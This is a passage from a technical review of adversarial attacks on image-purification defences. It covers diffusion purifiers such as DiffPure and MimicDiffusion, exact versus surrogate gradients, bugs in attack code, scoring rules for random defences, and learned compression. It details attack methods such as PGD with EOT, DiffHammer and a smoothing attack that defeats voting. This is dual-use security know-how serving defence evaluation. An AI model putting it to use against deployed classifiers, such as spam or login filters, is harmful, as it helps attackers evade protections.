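| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | adjoint, by later accounts | DiffAttack | probably 128 or fewer | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws per step | 256 | 48.05% |
| MEFA (May 2026) | exact | APGD, 100 steps, 20 draws per step | 510 | 45.69% |

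DiffAttack's sample size of 128 is inferred from its results, which are all whole multiples of 1/128. With 128 images, chance can shift an accuracy near 47% up or down by eight or nine points, and with 510 images by about four. The last four rows are therefore indistinguishable, but 70.64% is clearly higher than all of them.

The table can't show which improvement caused the drop, because the attacks also differ in their number of steps and draws. It also doesn't show that exact gradients work better than surrogate ones. Kassis and colleagues quote Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, which would put their attack slightly ahead, but the original paper gives 46.84%. Exact gradients did do better by 4.3 points in a majority-vote test on a larger classifier.

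For a closer comparison, the MEFA team ran DiffAttack on its own 510 images. On a single new draw, DiffPure kept 55.49% accuracy under DiffAttack and 45.69% under the exact-gradient attack. The team warns that an attack can look too successful if an image counts as broken the first time any draw during the attack gives a wrong label, because the next draw may well give the right one.

Measured accuracy also fell on ImageNet at 4/255. With a ResNet-50 classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93%. Accuracy was 28.13% under DiffAttack and 24% under MEFA's attack, though MEFA's figure comes from only 100 images.

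### PGD against AutoAttack

Nie and colleagues chose AutoAttack because researchers generally used it to compare adversarially trained networks. It combines four attacks and is usually stronger than plain PGD, but Lee and Kim found that PGD was stronger against diffusion purifiers. With a budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with 20 draws per step. For ADP the figures were 59.53% and 33.48%, and the second almost exactly matched what Croce and colleagues had measured. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which limits the length of the whole perturbation, PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only about two points more than AutoAttack did.

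A likely reason is that attacks differ in what they do after an image is first misclassified. An attack on a deterministic defence can stop there, because the same image will be misclassified every time, but a random defence may misclassify an image on one draw and classify it correctly on the next. Kang and colleagues therefore kept optimising every image, including those already misclassified, to make misclassification more likely on future draws. PGD does this automatically if it runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the final image.

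Later results suggest that the individual attacks in AutoAttack aren't the problem. The MEFA team ran APGD, one of those attacks, but saved the image with the highest loss, and measured 45.69% accuracy, close to the 43.53% it found under PGD. Lee and Kim's advice still makes sense for anyone using AutoAttack's default version. They recommend PGD averaged over draws, with gradients through the full defence if there is enough memory and surrogate gradients otherwise.

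### What weak gradients had hidden

Nie and colleagues credited much of DiffPure's robustness to the randomness of its reverse process. Under their attack, a version with a deterministic reverse process kept only 39.86% accuracy, 31 points less than the random one. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later made a similar comparison with checkpointed gradients. The random process kept 45.83% accuracy and a deterministic one 41.21%, a gap of less than five points. The two papers used somewhat different methods, but most of the original gap probably arose because randomness hindered the original attack.

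The long reverse process also added little robustness. Li and colleagues found that the deterministic version was about as robust with one reverse step (41.41%) as with 100, and that using one step lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. An attacker can backpropagate through one step without special techniques.

Nie and colleagues also reported that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Lee and Kim repeated the test with better gradients and a five-step purifier. One such classifier had 69.03% accuracy under attack on its own, 58.24% with the purifier at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. Removing the purifier would have improved robustness, as with several defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested.

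### Errors in exact-gradient code

An attack can use checkpointing and still compute the gradient incorrectly. Kassis and colleagues cite an earlier attack that left DiffPure with 62.11% accuracy using supposedly exact gradients. Their code reduced accuracy to 48.05% in 10 steps, although earlier attacks had used up to 100. They traced the difference to several faults in existing implementations.

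A widely used library converts the time t into a different number format before solving the equation. If the checkpointing code doesn't do the same, small rounding differences build up, and the backward pass evaluates the network at the wrong times. Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. The error was more than 90% as long as the correct gradient once t* reached 0.03, and just as long at DiffPure's setting of 0.1. They think several earlier attacks probably had this fault, but they don't demonstrate it for each one.

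Most earlier attacks averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 draws. Kassis and colleagues tested various numbers of draws, estimating the gradient 20 times with each and measuring how much the estimates differed. The spread shrank quickly up to about 64 draws and little after that. Running the draws in parallel let them use 128, which makes the typical error about 2.5 times smaller than with 20. It is less clear that the smaller error improves the attack. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of draws from 20 to 40, accuracy fell only from 45.83% to 45.64%.

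**Missing guidance gradients.** In GDMP, the input is both the starting point of the process and the reference for the guidance at every step. Basic checkpointing computes gradients only through the starting point. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software discards by default. This omission matters even more for MimicDiffusion, a later purifier in which the input affects the output only through the guidance.

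On one image purified by GDMP, leaving out these terms produced an error vector more than 10,000 times as long as the correct gradient. But Lee and Kim had already reduced GDMP's accuracy to about 24% without these terms, and the corrected attack reduced it only to 19.53%. The size of a gradient error is evidently a poor guide to how much it weakens an attack. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, not its length, and a surrogate process may avoid some of the error.

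Kassis and colleagues also found that the processor could run slightly different routines on the forward and backward passes, which caused an error of less than 0.01%. They traced the weak results of another attack, DiffHammer, to code that stored images from small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger.

The new code corrected several faults at once and also used more draws, so the fall from 62.11% to 48.05% doesn't show which fault mattered most. But the MEFA result supports the corrected figure. The MEFA team wrote its own checkpointing code, checked that its gradients matched ordinary backpropagation to about one part in a million, and measured nearly the same accuracy. Both figures are for a single draw. When Kassis and colleagues required a correct label on all ten draws, accuracy on a larger classifier fell to 17.19%.

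### Steering the diffusion model

Kassis and colleagues argue that the network in a diffusion purifier is a trained model with errors of its own, and they offer a theorem to show that an ordinary gradient attack exploits those errors. Some researchers had treated the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker could only try to evade. This view drew support from the theory of an ideal diffusion model, in which the network predicts noise perfectly and the reverse process almost never produces an unnatural image.

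Let Q(x) be the probability that the system mislabels the attacked image x, averaged over all draws. If τ stands for the whole sequence of images from x(t*) to x̂(0), then

$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid \hat{x}(0))\; p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau.$$

For any given purified image, the classifier's output doesn't depend on what x was. Only the probability of reaching that image does, so

$$\nabla Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid \hat{x}(0))\; \nabla_x\, p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau.$$

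Suppose the purifier turns x into an image that the classifier labels correctly on 90% of draws and one that it mislabels on 10%. The attacker can succeed by making the mislabelled image more likely, without changing how the classifier labels either image. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack makes the diffusion model generate adversarial images.

They then rewrite Q as an average over the random numbers the defence draws. The gradient is then the average of the gradients from individual draws, which is what EOT computes. With N independent draws, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N.

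The proof correctly describes the attack's objective, provided that all the functions are smooth enough, but it proves less than the theorem's wording suggests. The attack never changes the diffusion model's weights, although Kassis and colleagues describe it as optimising them. Their notation expresses the input's influence on the network as if it were a change in the weights. The argument also applies to any smooth, random cleaning step, so it doesn't identify a weakness peculiar to diffusion. The claim that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier" depends on which of the two forms one looks at, since the gradient that the attacker computes passes through both the diffusion model and the classifier.

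Most importantly, the theorem gives no lower bound on Q. An attacker could follow the correct gradient and still fail if no perturbation within the budget makes a wrong label likely enough. The theorem shows that an attacker can influence the purifier, but only the measured accuracies show how much.

### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim used their stronger attack to design a new defence. It purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten runs of this process. Under PGD it kept 55.82% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, nine points more than DiffPure. The best adversarially trained network of that size in their comparison kept 66.01%. The eight rounds take 470 reverse steps, far too many for ordinary backpropagation on their hardware, so the 55.82% was measured with surrogate gradients and might be lower with exact ones.

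Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model itself. DiffPure uses a model that learned to remove random noise from clean images, and relies on added noise to make attacked images look similar enough. ADBM, short for Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, also learns from attacked images. If T is the noise level at which purification starts, x the clean image and δ the perturbation, the network's training input at level t is

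$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z + c_t\,\delta, \qquad c_t = \frac{\alpha_T(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}.$$

The network learns to predict the noise and the perturbation together. At t = T, c_t equals √α_T, so the perturbation is as strong as it is in a real attacked image. At t = 0, c_t is zero, and the reverse process should end at the clean image.

Li and colleagues tested ADBM with exact checkpointed gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, after checking on DiffPure that doubling the number of steps or draws did not meaningfully strengthen the attack. On CIFAR-10, ADBM was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure, with similar clean accuracy. The gain is modest compared with the roughly 25 points that DiffPure had lost in re-tests, but the test was much harder than the one that produced DiffPure's original 70.64%. ADBM's developer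 has to generate attacks for training, which removes some of purification's appeal. Li and colleagues report that ADBM is still much more robust than adversarial training against kinds of attack not used in its training.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs hidden parts of an image from the rest. Dou and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations change which visible patches the network relies on, making the reconstruction much worse. Their defence therefore adjusts the input at test time to restore the normal relationships between patches. They also built a version on a diffusion model, and claim the best results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet under adaptive attacks.

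The theory behind the defence supports it against perturbations that disturb the relationships between patches. It shows that a larger disturbance guarantees a larger reconstruction error, which the defence can then reduce. The theory doesn't rule out a perturbation that changes the label while leaving those relationships almost intact, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for one. A proper search needs gradients through the whole test-time optimisation, the same kind of long computation that made DiffPure look stronger than it was.

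## How to score a defence that gives random answers

DiffPure can label an attacked image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next, so an evaluator has to decide how many draws to make and how to combine the answers. In one set of tests, its accuracy was 17% by one rule and 39% by another. Random defences had this problem before diffusion purifiers existed, but it didn't matter for those of 2018 because they failed on almost every draw.

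### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299 × 299 ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330. They placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame padded with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The defence needed no retraining and lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second in the 2017 competition that the guided denoiser won.

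Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern of resizing and padding, but called this "computationally impossible". They instead attacked 21 fixed patterns at once. Their strongest iterative attack on an Inception-v3 classifier succeeded on over 99% of those patterns, but the classifier was still 62.9% accurate on randomly chosen ones. An attack with a single large step and a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The same kind of attack reduced accuracy to 33.0% without the defence, so resizing and padding gave no visible protection against it.

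An attacker can estimate the average gradient from a small random sample of patterns instead of trying every one. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, with a smaller budget of about 8. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that this averaging within each step was unnecessary. The EOT attack had used 30 patterns in each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradients per image. PGD with one random pattern per step also fooled the classifier every time, after 200 steps. If most patterns require similar changes to the image, the attack averages over them across successive steps.

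Averaging within each step matters more when the gradients vary more between random draws. Gao and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds strong random noise to the image. With 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten gradients at each step and 34.8% when it used one. Diffusion purifiers are also random enough for averaging to help. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 69.04% accuracy for DiffPure against an attack with one draw per step and 55.96% against an attack with ten, though the second attack also needed ten times as many gradients.

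### Why training and voting can undo the protection

A classifier is invariant to a random transformation if it gives a picture the same label however the transformation randomly changes it. Developers usually train for invariance, because a classifier that hasn't seen transformed pictures makes more mistakes on them. But a perfectly invariant classifier gives the same answers with the transformation as without it, so the transformation can't protect it.

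Gao and colleagues worked through the trade-off for inputs that are single numbers. Inputs in classes +1 and −1 are normally distributed with means of 1 and −1, respectively, and a variance of 1. The classifier outputs the sign of x, and the attacker may shift x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ² to the input. This moves the class means to 2 and 0, so the classifier's boundary at 0 is in the wrong place until retraining moves it to 1.

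Taking a majority vote over many draws then restores the original classifier. After retraining, each draw outputs the sign of x + θ − 1. Since θ − 1 is positive as often as negative, most draws agree with the sign of x. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Version | Correct before the attack | Still correct, as a share of those | Correct under attack, as a share of all inputs |
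|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness using the third column, where noise appears to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. That column leaves out inputs that the noise causes the model to misclassify before the attack begins. The last column uses the ordinary definition of robust accuracy, which includes those inputs, and noise never improves it.

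The same trade-off appeared in tests on real images. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations to images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet and took a vote over 500 predictions. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Their proof covers only the simple setting, which doesn't include diffusion purification. A purifier changes an image systematically as well as randomly, so a vote over many purified copies won't necessarily agree with the undefended classifier. Voting could therefore keep some real protection.

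### Four ways to score the same answers

Let Q be the probability that the system mislabels a particular attacked image on one draw. An evaluator can score that image in at least four ways.

- **Single-draw scoring** runs the defence once and records whether the label is correct. The image passes with probability 1 − Q.
- **Worst-of-N scoring** runs it N times and passes the image only if every label is correct. The probability is (1 − Q)^N.
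- **Majority-vote scoring** also runs it N times, but checks only the most common label.
- **Expected-classifier scoring** averages the classifier's probability for each label over all possible draws, and checks the label with the highest average.

If r stands for the random numbers in one draw and f_c for the classifier's probability for label c, the expected classifier outputs

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_c(g_r(x))\right].$$

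In practice, an evaluator estimates this average from a finite number of draws.

Take an image that the system mislabels on 20% of draws. It fails a single draw with probability 0.20. It fails at least one of ten independent draws with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. The probability of six or more failures in ten is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.006.$$

If there are only two labels and ties count as correct, this is also the probability that the vote fails. With more labels, the wrong votes may be split among several labels, which makes the correct label more likely to win.

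The expected classifier's answer depends on the confidence of each draw as well as on how many draws are wrong. Suppose there are two labels, 80% of draws are right, and the wrong draws give the correct label a probability of 1%. If the right draws give it 90%, its average probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.722, and the expected classifier is right. If they give it only 60%, the average is 0.482, and the expected classifier is wrong.

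The scoring rules can also rank defences differently. For example, defence A might always label the same 80% of attacked images correctly and mislabel the rest, while defence B labels each attacked image correctly on 80% of random draws.

| Score | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 80% | 80% |
| Worst of ten | 80% | 11% |
| Majority of ten | 80% | 99% |

Testing a defence with one random draw on each of several hundred images gives an unbiased estimate of its average single-draw accuracy, even though one draw is weak evidence about any particular image. Kassis and colleagues therefore go too far in calling single-draw evaluation statistically invalid. But it can't distinguish A from B, and the difference matters to anyone deploying the defence.

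### Attackers who try again

Worst-of-N scoring describes an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this advantage the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Resubmitting an image to a deterministic defence gains nothing because the answer never changes.

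Lucas and colleagues showed this effect in randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each input. They compared it with a version using the same noise for every prediction. With enough attempts, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per vote. Voting makes most answers stable, but an image whose votes are nearly tied can still get different labels on different attempts.

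In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this threat to diffusion purifiers. They proved that an unbiased estimate of robustness over M submissions requires at least M test draws per image. If each submission succeeds with probability Q, the defence survives all M with probability (1 − Q)^M, which is a polynomial of degree M in Q. The average of any score computed from N independent draws is a polynomial of degree at most N, so with fewer than M draws it cannot equal the survival probability for every value of Q.

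For the image with Q = 0.2, an evaluator who makes one draw will see the defence succeed 80% of the time and may conclude that the image is safe, but its chance of surviving ten submissions is only 11%. Images with mixed results are common. When Wang and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 46.3% of images fooled the system on some draws but not others. Their attack left an average accuracy of 42.54% and a worst-of-ten accuracy of 22.66%.

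Repeated draws also cause errors on clean images. For these images, DiffPure's average accuracy was 90.98% and its worst-of-ten accuracy was 76.56%. An attacker who needed only one error per image could therefore submit clean images up to ten times each and succeed on almost a quarter of them. A worst-of-ten score under attack should always appear beside the same score for clean images, because otherwise readers will attribute to the attack errors that the defence makes without it.

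Purification can also make an adversarially trained classifier more vulnerable to resubmission. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own, but with DiffPure in front of it, the strongest attacks tried reduced average accuracy to 51.75% and worst-of-ten accuracy to 35.15%.

This threat is more realistic for some systems than for others. A login service can block an account after a few failures, and Wang and colleagues chose ten attempts partly because of such limits. Kassis and colleagues note that a spam or phishing filter often keeps no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker can retry indefinitely. With unlimited attempts, any image with Q above zero will eventually fool the system.

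### DiffPure by two scores

Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with both worst-of-ten and majority-vote scoring. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, which is larger than in most earlier comparisons.

| Attack | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer with full gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% |

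BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, and the majority-vote accuracy of 72.27% in the BPDA row reflects this. But its worst-of-ten accuracy is 32.81%, which is lower than the majority-vote accuracy for either full-gradient attack. Someone who compared results from different papers without checking the scoring rule could easily conclude that BPDA was the strongest of the three attacks.

Voting seems to preserve some protection against attacks with this kind of budget, but the system must purify each image eight or ten times. In similar tests on ImageNet at 4/255, with eight draws, DiffPure kept 12.11% worst-case accuracy and 29.69% majority-vote accuracy.

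DiffHammer is designed to exploit differences between draws. Suppose brightening part of an image fools the system on 60% of draws, and darkening the same part fools it on the other 40%. EOT averages the two directions, so they partly cancel. DiffHammer estimates the largest group of draws on which a single perturbation could fool the system, and gives their gradients more weight. It also combines the gradients at the classifier's input and backpropagates the result through only one representative purification. This takes about a tenth as long as computing the full gradient for all ten draws.

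Kassis and colleagues argue that this selection has no advantage once the gradients are correct. DiffHammer and AutoAttack did differ by only three images under majority voting, but under worst-of-ten scoring they differed by 18 images out of 256, which is harder to dismiss as chance. This pattern makes sense because DiffHammer concentrates on a subset of draws. Fooling that subset is enough to cause one error in ten draws, but it overturns a majority vote only if the subset contains more than half of the draws. Evaluators should therefore choose an attack that suits the score they plan to report.

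Accuracy fell much further for MimicDiffusion, the purifier that uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attacks that left out the guidance gradients. Kassis and colleagues included those gradients and measured 2.73% worst-case accuracy and 25.78% majority-vote accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

These figures come from 128 draws, so the 2.73% isn't comparable with DiffPure's worst-of-ten result. An image that fails on only 2% of draws has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 128. The majority-vote figure is better evidence against the original claim, because the attack must make many of the 128 draws wrong to overturn the vote, and it did so for most images.

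### Stopping at the first wrong draw

The MEFA team warned against counting an attack as a success the first time a random draw makes the defence give a wrong answer, because the attack may just have had a lucky draw. It therefore scored each finished image on a new draw.

The same warning applies to the worst-of-ten results above. Kassis and colleagues ran the attack for up to 100 steps, made new draws at each step and stopped as soon as the attack succeeded. A "worst-of-ten" test can therefore include up to 1,000 draws. If a defence fails on 1% of draws for an image, it would pass a test of ten draws about 90% of the time, but would almost never pass a test of 1,000.

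Majority voting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The image with Q = 0.2 loses a vote of ten with probability 0.0064. If Q stayed the same throughout the attack, the chance of losing at least one of 100 votes would be 1 − (1 − 0.0064)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. Some images counted as broken under majority voting might therefore pass a new vote.

Wang and colleagues argue that checking at each step leaks no information, because each check uses random draws that the attack hasn't yet used. This is true of any one step, but their published algorithm reports the lowest robustness found at any step, and choosing the lowest of many noisy results biases the estimate downwards. The lowest figure is meaningful if the attacker can submit every intermediate image to the real system. It is too pessimistic if the attacker prepares one image in private, because the defender will draw new random numbers,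 and an image that fooled the attacker's own copy may not fool the real system.

AutoAttack made DiffPure look too robust because it stopped attacking each image at the first wrong label. Liu and colleagues found this fault even in the version for random defences. They changed the code to test each candidate on 20 random draws and keep the candidate with the lowest accuracy. This reduced DiffPure's measured accuracy from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% they found with PGD.

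Their results also suggest another explanation for the gap between 62.11% and 48.05%, which Kassis and colleagues attributed to faulty gradients. Liu and colleagues had already reached 48.93% with their own gradients by running PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws at each. The better choice of final image and the longer attack can explain nearly all of the gap. Accurate gradients may still have made the attack faster, since Kassis and colleagues took only ten steps, though with 128 draws at each.

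A second comparison between the two teams has a similar problem. Kassis and colleagues tested each finished image on 20 draws and counted it as broken if the defence failed on any of them, which left DiffPure with 30.86% accuracy. They compared this with the 56.25% from the corrected AutoAttack. But Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 draws to choose the adversarial example, not as a pass-or-fail test of the finished one. Part of the 25-point difference may therefore come from the scoring.

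### A smoother attack that defeats voting

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat majority voting. It relies on smooth changes, which the purifier's noise hides less well than abrupt ones.

The attack, adapted from a method for removing image watermarks, passes the picture through a series of smoothing filters. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and here the attacker can choose different weights for every pixel. If F_w is the series of filters with weights w, and δ is a direct change to the image, the attacker solves

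$$\min_{w,\,\delta}\; \ell\left(F_w(x+\delta),\,y\right) + c\,\max\left\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\left(x,\,F_w(x+\delta)\right) - 0.05,\; 0\right\}.$$

The first term falls as the defended system becomes less likely to output the correct label. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. The second term penalises LPIPS values above 0.05, and the attacker discards any result that exceeds this limit.

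On CIFAR-10, with 128 draws per vote, the attack left DiffPure with 2.73% accuracy using the smaller classifier and 3.13% using the larger one. On ImageNet, with eight draws per vote, accuracy was 0% for all three classifiers tested. Pairing DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier didn't help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 0.78%.

The earlier tests used a different budget. The perceptual limit here allows some pixels to change by much more than 8/255 if the picture still looks similar, so the fall from 39.45% to about 3% doesn't measure the effect of smoothness alone. It also doesn't contradict a robustness claim limited to changes of up to 8/255. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work and ran no new study with human viewers. The result is still a serious objection to using DiffPure with voting in practice, because a real attacker cares whether people notice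 the change and has no reason to respect a limit on each pixel.

### Whether the robustness comes from the randomness

Lucas and colleagues argue that developers should avoid randomness where they can. To find out how much randomness contributed to DiffPure's robustness, they reset the random seed before each prediction so that the defence added the same noise every time. Under APGD, this fixed version kept 67% accuracy, which is 76% of the original's 88%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns were enough to match the original. They concluded that most of the robustness came from deterministic denoising.

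Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by giving the attacker the random numbers that the defence would use in the test. They call this the deterministic white-box setting. They attacked a purifier similar to DiffPure, but with a smaller diffusion network, on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Random numbers the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise added before the reverse process | 45.41% |
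| The noise added during the reverse process | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

When the attacker knew all the random numbers, the purifier kept only 36% of its robustness. A version with a deterministic reverse process lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions, and can be weak at removing adversarial changes.

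The results may disagree partly because the teams held different sources of noise fixed. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness, but the standard version also adds noise at every reverse step. If that later noise still varied in their experiment, the closest comparison is the second row of the table, where the purifier kept 96% of its robustness. If the seed fixed all the noise, the closest comparison is the last row.

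The attacks also differed in strength. DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 89%, so an attack that leaves 88% has hardly tested it. Later attacks left less than 50%. The ratio of 67 to 88 is therefore weak evidence of how the two versions would compare under an effective attack. Liu and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they used full gradients averaged over ten draws when the attacker didn't know the random numbers. It still isn't definitive, since a longer attack lowered their 47.27% to 41.02%.

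Even the rapid recovery with two or three noise patterns has more than one explanation. The defence may need little randomness, as Lucas and colleagues inferred. The recovery may also occur because a perturbation that must work for three patterns is harder to find than one that must work for only one. Switching patterns between attack steps can also make the gradients inconsistent, which would weaken the attack without making the defence safer.

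To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the noise would come from a list of 128 patterns and averaged the gradients over all of them. The resulting perturbations raised the loss much less than perturbations made for one known pattern. Because the attacker knew all the possible patterns, the difference suggests no single direction works well for all of them. The test used one-step perturbations on 128 images and measured loss, so it doesn't show how much accuracy this effect protects.

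Together, the results favour Liu and colleagues on diffusion purifiers. Much of the measured robustness comes from unpredictable noise, and some of that protection is real as long as the attacker can't predict the noise. Purification also gives some protection without unpredictability, since 16.80% remained, compared with 0% for the classifier alone.

This creates a problem for the advice to make random defences deterministic. Fixing DiffPure's seed would stop an attacker from gaining by resubmitting an input, but anyone who learned the seed could attack under the conditions in the last row of the table, where accuracy was lowest. Voting over fresh random draws avoids a reusable seed and makes resubmission less useful, but it requires more computation.

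Liu and colleagues instead tried to improve the purification by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, reshaped to resemble the random noise it normally learns to remove. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under their longer attack. Accuracy also improved when the attacker knew all the random numbers, so the gain did not depend entirely on unpredictability.

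### Purifiers that give the same answer every time

Deterministic purifiers such as FlowPure (2025) and PurSAMERE (2026) avoid the scoring problem because they always give the same output for the same image. Single-draw, worst-of-N and majority-vote accuracy are therefore equal, and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. The attacker also doesn't need EOT, because every run gives the same gradient.

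A deterministic purifier gets no help from unpredictability, so a fair comparison with a random one would include the random purifier's accuracy against an attacker who knows its noise, as well as against one who doesn't. For the random purifier that Liu and colleagues tested, those figures were 16.80% and 47.27%. A deterministic purifier can still leave an attacker without a useful gradient. PixelDefend made no random choices when it cleaned an image, but its developers' own attack failed because the cleaning involved such a long chain of computations.

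## Learned image compression: whether realistic reconstruction gives real robustness

Many learned image compressors also produce the same output every time they are given the same image, and some are fast enough to attack on thousands of images. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues placed several of them in front of ImageNet classifiers and attacked each combined system with full knowledge of it. Accuracy stayed much higher with compressors that produce realistic images than with the others. The paper, one of the strongest recent cases for restoration, concludes that realism itself makes a defence robust.

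It also re-tests the group's own work. Four months earlier, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) had recommended learned compression in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, after tests on ten easy ImageNet classes. With HiFiC, a compressor trained to produce realistic pictures, a ResNet-50 classifier kept 96% accuracy at 8/255 when the attack ignored the compressor, but only 20% when the attack ran through it.

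### Fidelity and realism

A learned compressor consists of two neural networks. An encoder turns the picture into a short list of rounded numbers, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from them. Developers train both to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{rate}} + \lambda D - \beta R, \qquad R = -d(p_{\hat X},\, p_X).$$

L_rate is the number of bits in the compressed file, which hardly matters in a defence. The distortion D is the average difference between a rebuilt picture and its original. The realism R measures the divergence d between the distribution of rebuilt pictures, p_X̂, and that of natural ones, p_X, which is zero when the two are identical. λ and β set the relative weights of the goals.

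Suppose a pixel in some foliage is equally likely to have been 100 or 200, and the compressed file doesn't record which. A decoder trained for low distortion outputs 150, which always gives a squared error of 2,500. A realistic decoder outputs 100 or 200. It is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 10,000, so its average squared error is 5,000. The first decoder is closer to the original on average, but it turns the leaves into a grey blur.

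Räber and colleagues think realism helps because it avoids unnatural artefacts that could confuse the classifier and because the invented detail hides the attacker's changes. But realism is a property of a whole collection of pictures and doesn't require any one of them to match its original. A system that ignored its input and returned a random genuine photograph would have perfect realism. Training also measures realism on ordinary inputs, so it provides little evidence about inputs that an attacker has chosen.

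### Results for low and high realism

Räber and colleagues' most direct attack was PGD with gradients taken through both the compressor and the classifier. They also used BPDA, with either the identity function or a trained U-Net standing in for the compressor. The U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, was trained to imitate the compressor on clean and noisy images. Another attack ignored the label and aimed to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible. For compressors with an adjustable realism setting, they also ran attacks using gradients computed at a different setting.

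The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under the attack they selected as most effective for each compressor.

| Compressor | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
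| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| ELIC (low realism) | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |

Räber and colleagues treat Hyperprior and HiFiC as low-realism and high-realism versions of the same design, but comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of realism. Clean accuracy was 78.7% with Hyperprior and 61.5% with HiFiC, so HiFiC probably discards much more of the picture, including more of the attack. MRIC and CRDR allow a better comparison, because each is a single network with an adjustable realism setting. In both, accuracy under attack rose steadily with realism. It was highest at intermediate levels of distortion, because too little left the attack in place and too much destroyed the picture.

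### The tests for gradient masking

The Hyperprior results show that a full-gradient attack can greatly overstate robustness. At 4/255, PGD with the true gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, no lower than on clean images. Replacing the gradients with random numbers gave almost the same result, but BPDA with the U-Net reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

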